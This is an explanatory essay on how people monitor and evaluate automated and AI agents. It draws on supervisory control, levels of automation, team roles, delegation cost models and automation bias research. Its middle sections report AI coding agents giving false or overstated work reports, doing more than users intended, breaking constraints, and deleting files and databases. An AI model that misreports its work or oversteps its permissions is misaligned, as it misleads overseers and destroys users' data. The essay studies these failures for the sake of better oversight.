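# How people monitor and evaluate automated agents as autonomy grows and roles differ

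## What does supervising an agent involve, and which roles can an agent take?

An automated agent is a software or robotic system that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal someone has given it. People have handed work to such systems for decades, in undersea vehicles, aircraft, power stations and military command centres, and now hand much of it to programs built on large language models. The person then supervises the agent by following what it does, judging what it produces and stepping in when it goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have examined this supervision since the 1960s.

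In *Agent Roles in Human Teams*, Lewis, Sycara and Payne imagined a person who tells an agent to book an inexpensive flight to Athens, leaving on Tuesday. The agent may well choose an itinerary with a 14-hour overnight layover in Memphis, another layover in Warsaw and an arrival on Thursday. This follows the instruction, which left out most of what the traveller wanted. By the time she has specified enough preferences to trust the agent's booking, she could have made it herself.

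The word "agent" has no agreed meaning in AI. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed how researchers define and measure agents and found that even the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI focuses on what the user receives, describing "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic focuses on who controls the steps, describing language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The vagueness has practical effects. In a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent cite, people were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

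Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without human input. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as something a developer sets on purpose. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have a lot if its task is narrow. Flexibility is how many different ways an agent may pursue a goal, and an agent can have autonomy without much of it. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs continuously in the background, unsupervised, with a calculator as its only tool. That agent has plenty of autonomy but hardly any flexibility. (They say it lacks "agency", the capacity to form and carry out an intention.) The Athens agent has both autonomy and flexibility. It may combine any airlines, airports and dates that a search turns up, which is how it came to include Memphis.

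Monitoring means following an agent's work as it happens to notice when to step in. Evaluation means judging whether the result and the way the agent reached it are acceptable. A traveller is monitoring when she watches the search and stops it at the Memphis connection, and evaluating when she reads the finished itinerary and rejects it. Evaluation alone comes too late if the agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket. The operator is the person responsible for both monitoring and evaluation, and may also be the agent's user. Oversight combines monitoring and evaluation with the power to correct or stop the agent.

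### Supervisory control

The engineer Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the standard account of this job, called supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes, while the system does the work. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) set out this account in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, after a two-day US National Research Council workshop with nine experts. They explain the name by analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff translate them into detailed actions, then summarize what happened for the manager. How closely the manager has to be involved depends on how intelligent the staff are. A computer can take the place of the staff in this exchange.

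In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer must close a control loop by itself. It reads its sensors, compares the readings with what the person asked for, acts, and reads the sensors again, with only blanket permission from the person. In a looser sense, supervisory control also covers a computer that expands an operator's command into detailed actions, or summarizes raw data for a display, without reacting to the results. Sheridan and Hennessy note that the operator may be unable to tell the difference, because everything she sees and does passes through the computer either way.

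The supervisor's work runs in a cycle of five functions:

- Planning is deciding what the computer should do automatically and when to shut it down. It includes setting subgoals.
- Instructing is programming those plans into the computer.
- Monitoring is watching the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and making minor adjustments as it goes.
- Intervening is breaking into the automatic operation to stop one task and start another, or to deal with an emergency by hand.
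- Learning is taking from the experience whatever will help with the next plan.

These functions feed back into one another at different speeds. Operators alternate between watching and adjusting at very short intervals, follow an intervention with new instructions less often, and apply lessons to planning only after a long delay. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* adds a sixth function, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. This is useful because an operator can see that something is wrong without knowing what.

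Machines can take over parts of all these supervisory tasks, in no fixed order. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy considered, electronics made the most serious interventions, triggering the main safeguards in an extreme abnormality. The operators took the follow-up actions and managed less threatening failures entirely themselves. In their example of a lift, the doors close automatically and a human intervenes, with an attendant pressing the "door open" button on seeing a passenger coming. The attendant does hardly any planning or instructing, only watching and this one override.

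The flight agent also does much of the planning. The traveller names a destination and the agent works out which sites to search and in what order, so she can instruct it in one sentence. She still chooses the goal, monitors the agent, intervenes and learns, though learning here means deciding whether to use the agent again and how to word the request. A developer can reduce her role in these tasks too, by having the agent report less or by giving her no way to interrupt it.

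Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, because the person must be able to set her own subgoals (no layover above four hours, for example). They also reported a belief, common at the time, that people were far better than any computer-based controller at finding the best course in nonroutine circumstances. That belief is outdated as a general claim about computers, but part of their reason for it, that nobody could put the criteria for a good outcome into numbers, has held up better. The traveller also has trouble putting her preferences into numbers.

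### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan also helped to produce the ten-level scale of automation from which later scales descend. It appeared in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the scale's usual modern wording, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves (management by consent), and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time (a form of management by exception). From level 7 upward the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

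A single ladder of this kind mostly describes deciding and acting. It covers little of what a machine does when it gathers and sorts information but leaves the decision to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system gets four ratings instead of one. *What to Automate* (2013) defines the type of automation as the component of human information processing that the machine supports, and the level as the division of control between person and machine. Degree of automation is a common term for the two combined, meaning how much of the whole task, from gathering information to acting, the machine does.

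Feng and colleagues describe a good example to apply this to, a language model agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. A user asks it to help her work out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools and request stay the same while the developer varies the agent's autonomy. Two of the versions are sorted by stage below.

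| Stage | Agent helps on demand | Agent leads and consults the user |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Suggests search queries; looks up concepts the user highlights | Surveys the literature and retrieves data; checks its references with the user |
| Information analysis | Summarises a report when the user asks | Reads selected works in depth and collects findings in a document |
| Decision and action selection | Leaves the plan, and the choice of reliable sources, to the user | Draws up the plan and revises it when the user wants changes |
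| Action implementation | Suggests completions for code the user is writing | Carries out the plan; the user can pause it but cannot take over |

The on-demand version does much of the analysis but makes almost no decisions, and a single average rating would hide that difference. In the version where the agent leads, it does most of the work at three of the stages, but the decision stage is near level 5 because the user reviews the plan before the work begins.

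Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their "operator" directs all of the agent's actions, a narrower meaning than the usual one of the person responsible for the agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of AI agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five levels, traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's older scale, and calls for more rigorous governance as the level rises.

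Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose types and levels of automation carefully because automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. The user of the on-demand agent reads, compares and plans. When the agent leads, she mostly checks its work, and a person who mostly checks may be poorly prepared when the automation fails.

### Situation awareness

To step in at the right moment, an operator has to know what is going on. Human factors researchers call this situation awareness. The most widely used account of it, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what will happen next.

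Suppose the research agent keeps requesting an article behind a paywall. An operator who notices the repeated requests has the first level, perception. She has the second if she realises that the agent is stuck rather than rechecking something for good reason, and the third if she foresees that the finished report will lack that source or that the agent will fill the gap with a made-up reference. A log of every request could help her notice the repetition without helping her understand it or foresee its effects.

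Situation awareness is separate from decision making, although decisions depend on it. Even a well-trained air traffic controller can make a bad decision if she misreads the traffic, and a novice may read it correctly but not know what to do about it. Someone who does a task by hand gains much of this awareness from doing it, while a supervisor depends on what the system shows her and what she thinks to ask.

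### Three roles in a team

Everything so far could describe one person facing one machine. In a team it also matters whose work the agent is doing, and who relies on it. Lewis and colleagues argued that the flexibility and autonomy which suit an agent to planning and acting for people also make it harder to monitor and evaluate, and that the degree of difficulty varies with the agent's role. They listed three roles, and gave the second of them three variants:

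- **Individual support.** The agent performs a subtask under one team member's management.
- **Teammate.** The agent is a more or less equal member of the team. It may do the tasks that would suit a human teammate, do a human's task in parallel so as to critique it, or do a human's task subject to monitoring.
- **Team support.** The agent supports the team as a whole.

Their example of individual support is a scheduling agent. The agent uses an algorithm to propose a schedule, and a person suggests a different order based on team goals that the algorithm didn't take into account. The agent then revises the schedule, and the person approves it and sends it to the team.

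A full teammate has to manage without that help. It has its own tasks, which other people's tasks depend on, and it must share information and goals and remain understandable to the team. Lewis and colleagues considered this extremely challenging for software, since people expect a colleague to show common sense and help without being asked. The other two variants are less demanding for the agent. Critiquing assumes that the task is complicated and a human expert does it best, but that the expert may overlook something a much simpler model would catch; it had been used most in medicine. When an agent does the task subject to monitoring, the person only has to watch and approve.

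Supporting the team means helping its members communicate, divide up tasks, coordinate and direct their attention. Lewis and colleagues were surprised to find that agents suit this role better than the teammate role. An agent can pass information to the right person without the elaborate model of the team it would need to take a human's place.

The typology came out of research on bringing software agents into military teams. *Calibrating trust to integrate intelligent agents into human teams* describes how the research began with TANDEM, a simulation in which people identify air, surface and submarine targets and choose a response under time pressure. In a second simulation, MokSAF, commanders planned routes to a shared meeting point. Lewis and colleagues offered the list tentatively, as representative of the roles that people had proposed for agents, and did not derive it from a theory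 or claim that it was complete. Sycara and Sukthankar (2006) later used the same three roles in *Literature Review of Teamwork Models*, and observed that mixed teams of humans and agents had received relatively little research.

*There is No "AI" in Teams* (Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues, 2021) describes an imagined storm rescue in which agents take different roles. A ground unit consists of a driver, a navigator, a medical first responder, a drone that looks for victims with thermal sensors, and a robotic ground vehicle that detects abnormal movement. The drone is a teammate because it has its own task and the medic cannot treat victims until they are found. Elsewhere, a system provides team support by projecting future destruction on a dashboard shared by a group of planners, who are debating where to send resources. A program that sorted the medic's notes would provide individual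 support.

Some researchers deny that a machine can be a teammate. Groom and Nass held that teaming is inherently human, partly because trust requires that both sides stand to lose something if it breaks down. Carter-Browne and colleagues reply that it is circular to define teammates as human and then exclude machines. They concede that an AI cannot trust emotionally, but think it could estimate how reliable and competent its colleagues are and depend on them accordingly. In *Intelligent Agents As Teammates*, Sukthankar, Shumaker and Lewis (2013) define a teammate by function, as one that fills a role a human would otherwise have to fill, which need not take human-level intelligence. This functional test seems sufficient for questions of oversight, because an operator has to account for how other people's work depends on the agent's, whatever the agent's standing in the group.

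### Role and level vary separately

Experiments by Lewis and colleagues suggest that the roles they define for agents are a separate dimension from levels of automation, although they mention the two together as ways of sorting agents. In MokSAF they compared three route-planning agents and classed them all as modified teammates. One computed the whole route, another found the best route within a corridor that the commander had drawn, and the last only checked a hand-drawn route for faults such as impassable terrain or too little fuel. Within this one broad role, the machine's share of the decision ranges from nearly all to none.

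In TANDEM, by contrast, the agents handled information and left people to identify the targets. One agent helped a team member with her own identification task by keeping track of the readings she had looked up. Another supported communication across the team by automatically passing each reading to whichever teammate needed it.

An agent's role and its level of automation partly overlap. When an agent does a human's task "subject to monitoring", the role depends on how much approval the person keeps, which is a matter of level. Still, an operator learns different things from each. She learns from the level how much the agent will do before she hears about it, and from the role whose goals it has to serve and who else will act on what it produces.

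An agent can also change role during a job. Lewis and colleagues consider what would happen if the scheduling agent were "promoted" to team member. It would have to adjust priorities as the person used to, which would require a far better model of the team's goals and of how members' tasks depend on one another, though the scheduling algorithm might not change. *Agent-Based Support for Human/Agent Teams* (Payne, Lenox and colleagues, 2000) describes an interface agent for MokSAF that can also supervise its user. A commander uses it to instruct other agents, but it also monitors the commander's progress and reallocates or modifies the subtasks if the commander fails at one.

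Designers have traditionally fixed the type and level of automation in advance, and *What to Automate* traces many of automation's unexpected problems to this habit. Advice on AI agents now assumes that an agent's role and autonomy will change more over time. Anthropic's *What a strong team looks like*, a lesson in an online course, covers the shift from "single-player" to "multiplayer" AI, in which an agent serves a team rather than one user. It recommends clear roles and a gradual release of responsibility to the agent, because mistakes do more harm in teams that complete tasks faster. Lewis and colleagues had already found that critiquing and approval both give people some indication of whether the agent could do the task independently, which can inform such a release. That evidence covers only the task people watched the agent do. If someone who knew the team's goals corrected each of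 an agent's schedules, the good schedules that resulted are little evidence of how the agent would set priorities without her.

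## Why are flexible, autonomous agents harder to monitor and evaluate?

Lewis and colleagues thought that the person using an agent had replaced computing power as the main limit on what it could do for her, because she has to explain what she wants and then make sense of the result. A flexible, autonomous agent chooses and takes steps for her, which saves her work but makes the agent harder to supervise because she knows less about those steps.

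Lewis and colleagues made an exception only for agents whose work is completely correct and deterministic, meaning that the same request always produces the same result. With any other agent, even in a simple exchange, the user may not know how far it has got, whether it will alert her to a failure, or whether it will do something she never authorised. They illustrated this claim with the Athens booking but did not test it directly. Much of the evidence now comes from research on AI agents, which points to several separate causes.

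### Instructions leave things out

The traveller whose agent routed her through Memphis and Warsaw never mentioned layovers or the day of arrival, because a human travel agent would have known what she wanted without asking. She could add a rule against overnight layovers, try again, and find that she also minds landing at three in the morning. People often notice a preference only when something violates it, so she has to judge the itinerary against what she meant rather than against her instruction.

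*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when it and its context together do not settle which actions the user wants. A travel request that is underspecified for one agent might therefore be enough for another that knows how the user usually travels.

Commanders in the MokSAF simulation had similar trouble. The agent that planned whole routes for them could use only information about the terrain, the vehicles and the areas they had marked on the map. A commander who wanted to avoid a village for political reasons had to express that restriction as a shape the agent could process. Commanders using this agent often said they wished they could draw the route by hand.

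Software developers now face the same problem daily. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. One described asking an agent for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent wrote code for exactly those stops, whereas a competent programmer would have made the length of the break adjustable. Another said that developers don't always know in advance how much guidance an agent will need.

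*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on versions of 48 computer tasks in which the goal, the context or the constraints (what the agent may touch and what needs approval) were ambiguous or missing. Over 20,160 runs, unclear goals cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73.0 points. Some of that fall was inevitable because the benchmark held agents to restrictions it had not disclosed, though users can do this too. Operators will notice the unfinished work that an unclear goal tends to leave, but a violated constraint is harder to spot because the work is usually finished and looks fine.

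More precise instructions help. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on vague requests to manage computer infrastructure. Where many services shared a control system, the rate at which agents did more than the user intended reached 60 to 77%. The paper recommends naming the exact resource to change as the easiest remedy available to the user.

### Watching the work

If the traveller had written a script to check three airline websites in order, she would know something was wrong when it opened a fourth. When a flexible agent opens a railway timetable, she can't tell whether it is lost or has found a cheap flight from a city two hours away by train.

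*GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) measured how closely a model kept to reference paths while following written directions through simulated buildings. Among 244 successful trips, median agreement with the reference path was about 90%, but in 9% of them agreement was below 50%. One of these trips involved a detour back to the kitchen and still ended 0.7 metres from the goal. A supervisor who halted the model at every large departure would have stopped 22 trips that were going to succeed. A departure is still a reason to look more closely, but it is no longer enough to show that something has gone wrong. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises automated graders that compare an agent with a single reference path, because they penalise legitimate exploration.

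Acceptable steps can also add up to a bad result. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that an agent left alone keeps switching between the thousands of possible solutions to a software problem. It makes an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgets it hours later and decides differently elsewhere. Someone checking either decision alone would find nothing wrong, because the problem is that the two are inconsistent.

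Speed makes agents even harder to monitor. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an incident in which the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted more than 460 files a second. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor destroyed a company's database in nine seconds.

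The developers in the interviews rarely monitored agents in real time, relying instead on rough cues such as an unusually long run. They also split work into small pieces so that each result would be easier to review. This seems sensible, but it means they depend mostly on evaluating the results.

### Judging the result

An operator can check a sum by redoing it, but that doesn't work for the report on generative AI and the American economy that Feng and colleagues' research agent might write. Two competent economists would choose different evidence and could reach different conclusions, so the operator has to judge whether the agent's choices were reasonable and whether anything important is missing. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about long texts and code, which often have no single correct answer.

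Code can at least be run, but a program that works may still be insecure, slow or hard to maintain. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 13 of them named subtle bugs that pass review, the most common worry. Reviewing unfamiliar code is also slow. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees spent quite some time trying to change a font size because they had not written the code. Others felt they had to review everything again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else.

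A person short of time will read the agent's own report instead of checking its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 such reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session, a user complained that tables were missing from a database. The agent added some code and said the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent had edited the code and its explanation was plausible, so the user could not have detected the failure from the report alone.

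Yang and colleagues also examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted when challenged, and found that 69% overstated success. Resolving a disputed report took, on average, 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of agent working time. The total time was longer, because the 12.7 minutes exclude the time users spent reading and thinking between messages.

Agents' reports also omit facts about the task. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a reader could learn about the state of a task. Readers recovered 92.7% of the facts from the full record, but 52.0% when they had only the agent's reports. The agents could answer 93.6% of the questions when asked, but an operator can't ask about a failed attempt or a workaround if she doesn't know it happened.

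An agent's reports may be least reliable while it is still working, when an operator could still step in. One agent in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) reported its progress properly 97.4% of the time at the end of a task but only 8.2% at intermediate checkpoints, the largest gap among the agents tested. Researchers have proposed ways to display an agent's work directly, but a fuller record takes longer to read.

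### Actions that cannot be undone

Most of these problems would be tolerable if the operator could always reverse a mistake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, a law professor asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Few people would have thought this job needed watching. The possible damage depended on what the agent could access, not on the size of the task.

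Horvitz (1999) proposed that an agent unsure of what the user wants should do less, but do it correctly, to spare the user the effort of undoing its work or backtracking. An agent following this rule might show the professor the new page numbers without changing the files, which would leave her more of the work.

### What delegation costs

Dealing with these difficulties can take up the time that an agent saves. Johnson and Vera (2019) describe the "autonomy paradox", in which the US Department of Defense's investments in autonomy raised its operating costs. They argue that technology designed without regard for how people will work with it can require more people, training and expertise.

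A simple model captures the trade-off. Delegation pays when the time spent specifying the task, checking the result and redoing the errors caught, plus the expected loss from errors missed, comes to less than the time the task takes by hand:

specifying + checking + (error chance × share caught × redoing) + (error chance × share missed × loss) < doing it by hand

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a task takes 20 minutes to do by hand, 4 minutes to specify for an agent and 6 minutes to check. The agent makes an error with probability 0.2. Checking catches 0.7 of errors, which the operator fixes by redoing the task in 20 minutes, and each missed error takes up 60 minutes of her time. Redoing adds 0.2 × 0.7 × 20 = 2.8 minutes on average, and missed errors add 0.2 × 0.3 × 60 = 3.6. The total is 4 + 6 + 2.8 + 3.6 = 16.4 minutes, so delegating saves a little time. If checking takes 12 minutes,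 the total rises to 22.4, and delegating with a check takes longer than doing the task by hand.

When goals are vague, people take longer to specify what an agent should do. Its work also takes longer to check when there are many possible paths, long records or open-ended results. Checks catch a smaller share of errors when the agent's reports are false but plausible, and errors do more harm when its actions can't be reversed.

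The operator could also skip checking. She would then spend 4 minutes specifying the task and 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes on missed errors, for a total of 16 minutes, compared with 16.4 with the shorter check and 22.4 with the longer one. When checking becomes slower, a person who counts only her own time may therefore skip it and keep delegating.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) modeled this problem formally in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker chooses how much to delegate and how much effort to put into checking. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. Her gain rises in proportion to the amount she delegates, so if delegating is worthwhile at all, she does best to delegate everything. Her best choice therefore switches abruptly between manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation, and two workers who differ only slightly in how well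 they spot errors can work in completely different ways.

### Do better agents need less checking?

One could object that more capable agents make fewer errors and so need less checking. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) notes a debate in which some practitioners already argue that people should review only high-risk changes.

In the model, the value of a check is the chance of an error, times the share of errors the check catches, times the time lost to a missed error minus the time needed to redo the task. With the original numbers, that is 0.2 × 0.7 × 40 = 5.6 minutes. If the chance of an error falls to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the check is worth 1.4 minutes, and the operator should drop it. The objection therefore holds for an agent that gets better at the same task with the same stakes.

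But people tend to give a better agent more important work. Suppose the improved agent gets access to a live database, where a missed error leads to 600 minutes of lost time. The last two rows below show the results, first with the original check and then with one that catches only half as many errors because the remaining ones are subtler.

| Situation | Delegating with a check (minutes) | Delegating without a check (minutes) |
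|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 16.4 | 16.0 |
| Checking takes 12 minutes | 22.4 | 16.0 |
| Error chance falls to 0.05 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| Same, but a missed error costs 600 minutes | 19.7 | 34.0 |
| Same, and checking catches 0.35 of errors | 29.9 | 34.0 |

The task still takes 20 minutes by hand. With the higher stakes, the agent that errs a quarter as often needs a check more than the original agent did, and even with that check it saves almost nothing. If the remaining errors are also harder to spot, the operator should do the work herself. Reviewing only high-risk changes fits the model well if someone can tell in advance which changes are risky. Judging by the professor's page numbers, this is not always easy.

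The person who decides whether to check may also not be the one who loses most from a missed error. If an employee loses 60 minutes to an error but her company loses 600, the third row describes her position and the fourth row her company's. She is better off skipping the check, even though her company would be much better off if she made it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi found the same conflict in their model, where a more capable AI can reduce the quality of work from people who are poor at checking, because they are tempted to delegate tasks they would have done more accurately themselves.

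They also fitted the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays, where a reading succeeded only if it matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. Working alone, the clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases and the AI in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician succeeded in 39.5% and took about a third less time. The fit implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, far below the 70% assumed above. However, the clinician's results with and without help differ by just two cases, and the exercise was meant to show how to apply the model, not to confirm it.

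All these calculations depend on the operator knowing how often the agent errs. She learns that mainly by checking, so if she stops because the agent has been reliable, she may not notice when a new version or a new kind of task changes the error rate. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model, workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much, and quality falls in a wider range of cases. Those who underestimate it do more by hand, which limits both the gains and the losses.

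## Does more automation leave people less able to handle its failures?

An operator who stops checking an agent also gets less practice at the work she would have to take over if it failed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial process can therefore worsen the problems with human operators that it was meant to remove. The paper discussed process plants and aircraft cockpits, where a computer handled normal operation and a person took over when something went wrong.

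### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument starts with a designer who considers people unreliable and automates as much as possible. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate, which form an arbitrary collection, and she gets little support for them. Mostly she has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

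Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and sends the output swinging around the target. After a long time spent watching, a veteran may control the plant like a beginner. If the readings start to swing, she may not know whether the fault or her own correction is responsible. She also needs more skill than usual, because a plant that needs her to take over is probably misbehaving already.

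Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

Even a fully skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. By the time they took over, they knew the current readings, had predicted what would happen next, and had begun deciding what to do. An operator who answers a sudden alarm has none of this, and must either act on very little information or take time she may not have to gather more.

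Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

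Bainbridge went further and called the monitor's task impossible. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then asks a person to check those decisions. That person cannot repeat the calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, using the same judgement the company found inadequate. This argument is strongest when the computer's task is fully specified. The traveller with the Athens booking could not search thousands of flights herself, but she can still judge the itinerary because she knows what she wants better than the agent does.

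The last irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the most investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene and so get the least practice on the job.

Bainbridge drew on existing studies and her own knowledge of industry. For instance, she knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Her paper gives reasons to expect that automation leaves operators less able to handle its failures, but no estimate of how large the effect is or how quickly it develops.

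### Out of the loop

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of the argument in a 1995 experiment. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system to help with it, a program that applies stored rules to recommend decisions. They varied how much control people kept, from deciding alone to leaving the decision to the program. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

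People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the automation failed. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept, and they lost less with intermediate levels of automation than with full automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since someone watching a program choose a route doesn't have to work out what the information means, as they would when choosing the route themselves.

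They called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The term covers the loss of both situation awareness and skill when a person watches a task instead of doing it. The experiment provides evidence mainly about awareness, because people can lose track of a situation within minutes, while the decline in skill that worried Bainbridge would take much longer to appear.

### Complacency and automation bias

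Complacency is monitoring and checking an automated system too little, usually because it has worked well so far. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of analyzing the available information oneself. It can lead to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it, or commission errors, where they follow wrong advice without verifying it or despite evidence against it.

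The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both errors in a NASA-funded project, reported in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to track a target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

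Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among students who had no aid and had to watch the instruments themselves. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Excessive faith in the aid doesn't seem to explain this, because on average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

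The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid raised the number of correct responses per event by about 0.13 when it worked and lowered it by about 0.52 when it didn't. If those effects stayed constant, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about a fifth of events, though people would probably check more carefully if it failed that often. The higher average score would justify keeping the aid unless the missed events were much more serious than the others.

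Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, provide evidence that making people check the automation is not enough to prevent commission errors. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which developed faults in its oxygen and nitrogen supplies. One group diagnosed and managed the faults by hand. The other three groups each had a different aid. One aid gave a diagnosis, another also recommended actions, and the most automated one also carried out the actions once the student confirmed them.

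The aids helped as long as they were right. Then, after almost three 40-minute blocks of correct diagnoses, every aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the experimenters had explicitly warned them to check. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to detect the error. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, an effect Manzey and colleagues describe as "looking-but-not-seeing". A record that an operator opened the right screens is therefore weak evidence that she evaluated their contents.

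### The lumberjack effect

These experiments suggest that more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested it in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, as they recount in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020).

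The meta-analysis ranked the systems within each experiment by how automated they were, with manual work lowest. A system ranked higher if it did more of the work at a given stage or also covered a later stage, so an aid that recommended a treatment ranked above one that only diagnosed the patient. The method cannot rank a system that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a late stage, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

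The analysts then ranked the results, counting two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly, and compared the two rankings using a correlation called Kendall's tau. It is +1 if every pair of conditions comes in the same order in both rankings, −1 if every pair comes in the opposite order, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. When only the results contain ties, the formula is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / √(all pairs × pairs without a tie)

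In the final block of the life-support experiment, for example, all the students managed faults by hand again. Those who had used either of the less automated aids controlled the oxygen level better than in their first manual block, while those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse. The two less automated aids count as tied, so of the three possible pairs, one is a tie and two link more automation with worse control. Tau is therefore −2 / √(3 × 2), or −0.82. Tau records only the order of the groups, so a value this strong can reflect a small loss. Manzey and colleagues called their evidence for the loss weak, and the students diagnosed faults no less accurately than before they had used the aids.

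The table shows, for each of the four main measures, the number of experiments in which it rose, stayed about the same or fell as automation increased.

| Measure | Rose | About the same | Fell | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.24 |
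| Situation awareness | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is by far the clearest result. The drop in manual performance is statistically significant but comes from only nine experiments. The reduction in workload just misses significance. The loss of situation awareness is just significant on a one-tailed test for a loss. The awareness measure also combined direct questions about the situation with errors such as following wrong advice, so part of the measured loss is automation bias.

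The meta-analysis also found that losses become most likely when automation crosses the boundary from analysing information to selecting actions. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that choosing actions themselves helps people stay aware of the situation. If manual takeover is a serious concern, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

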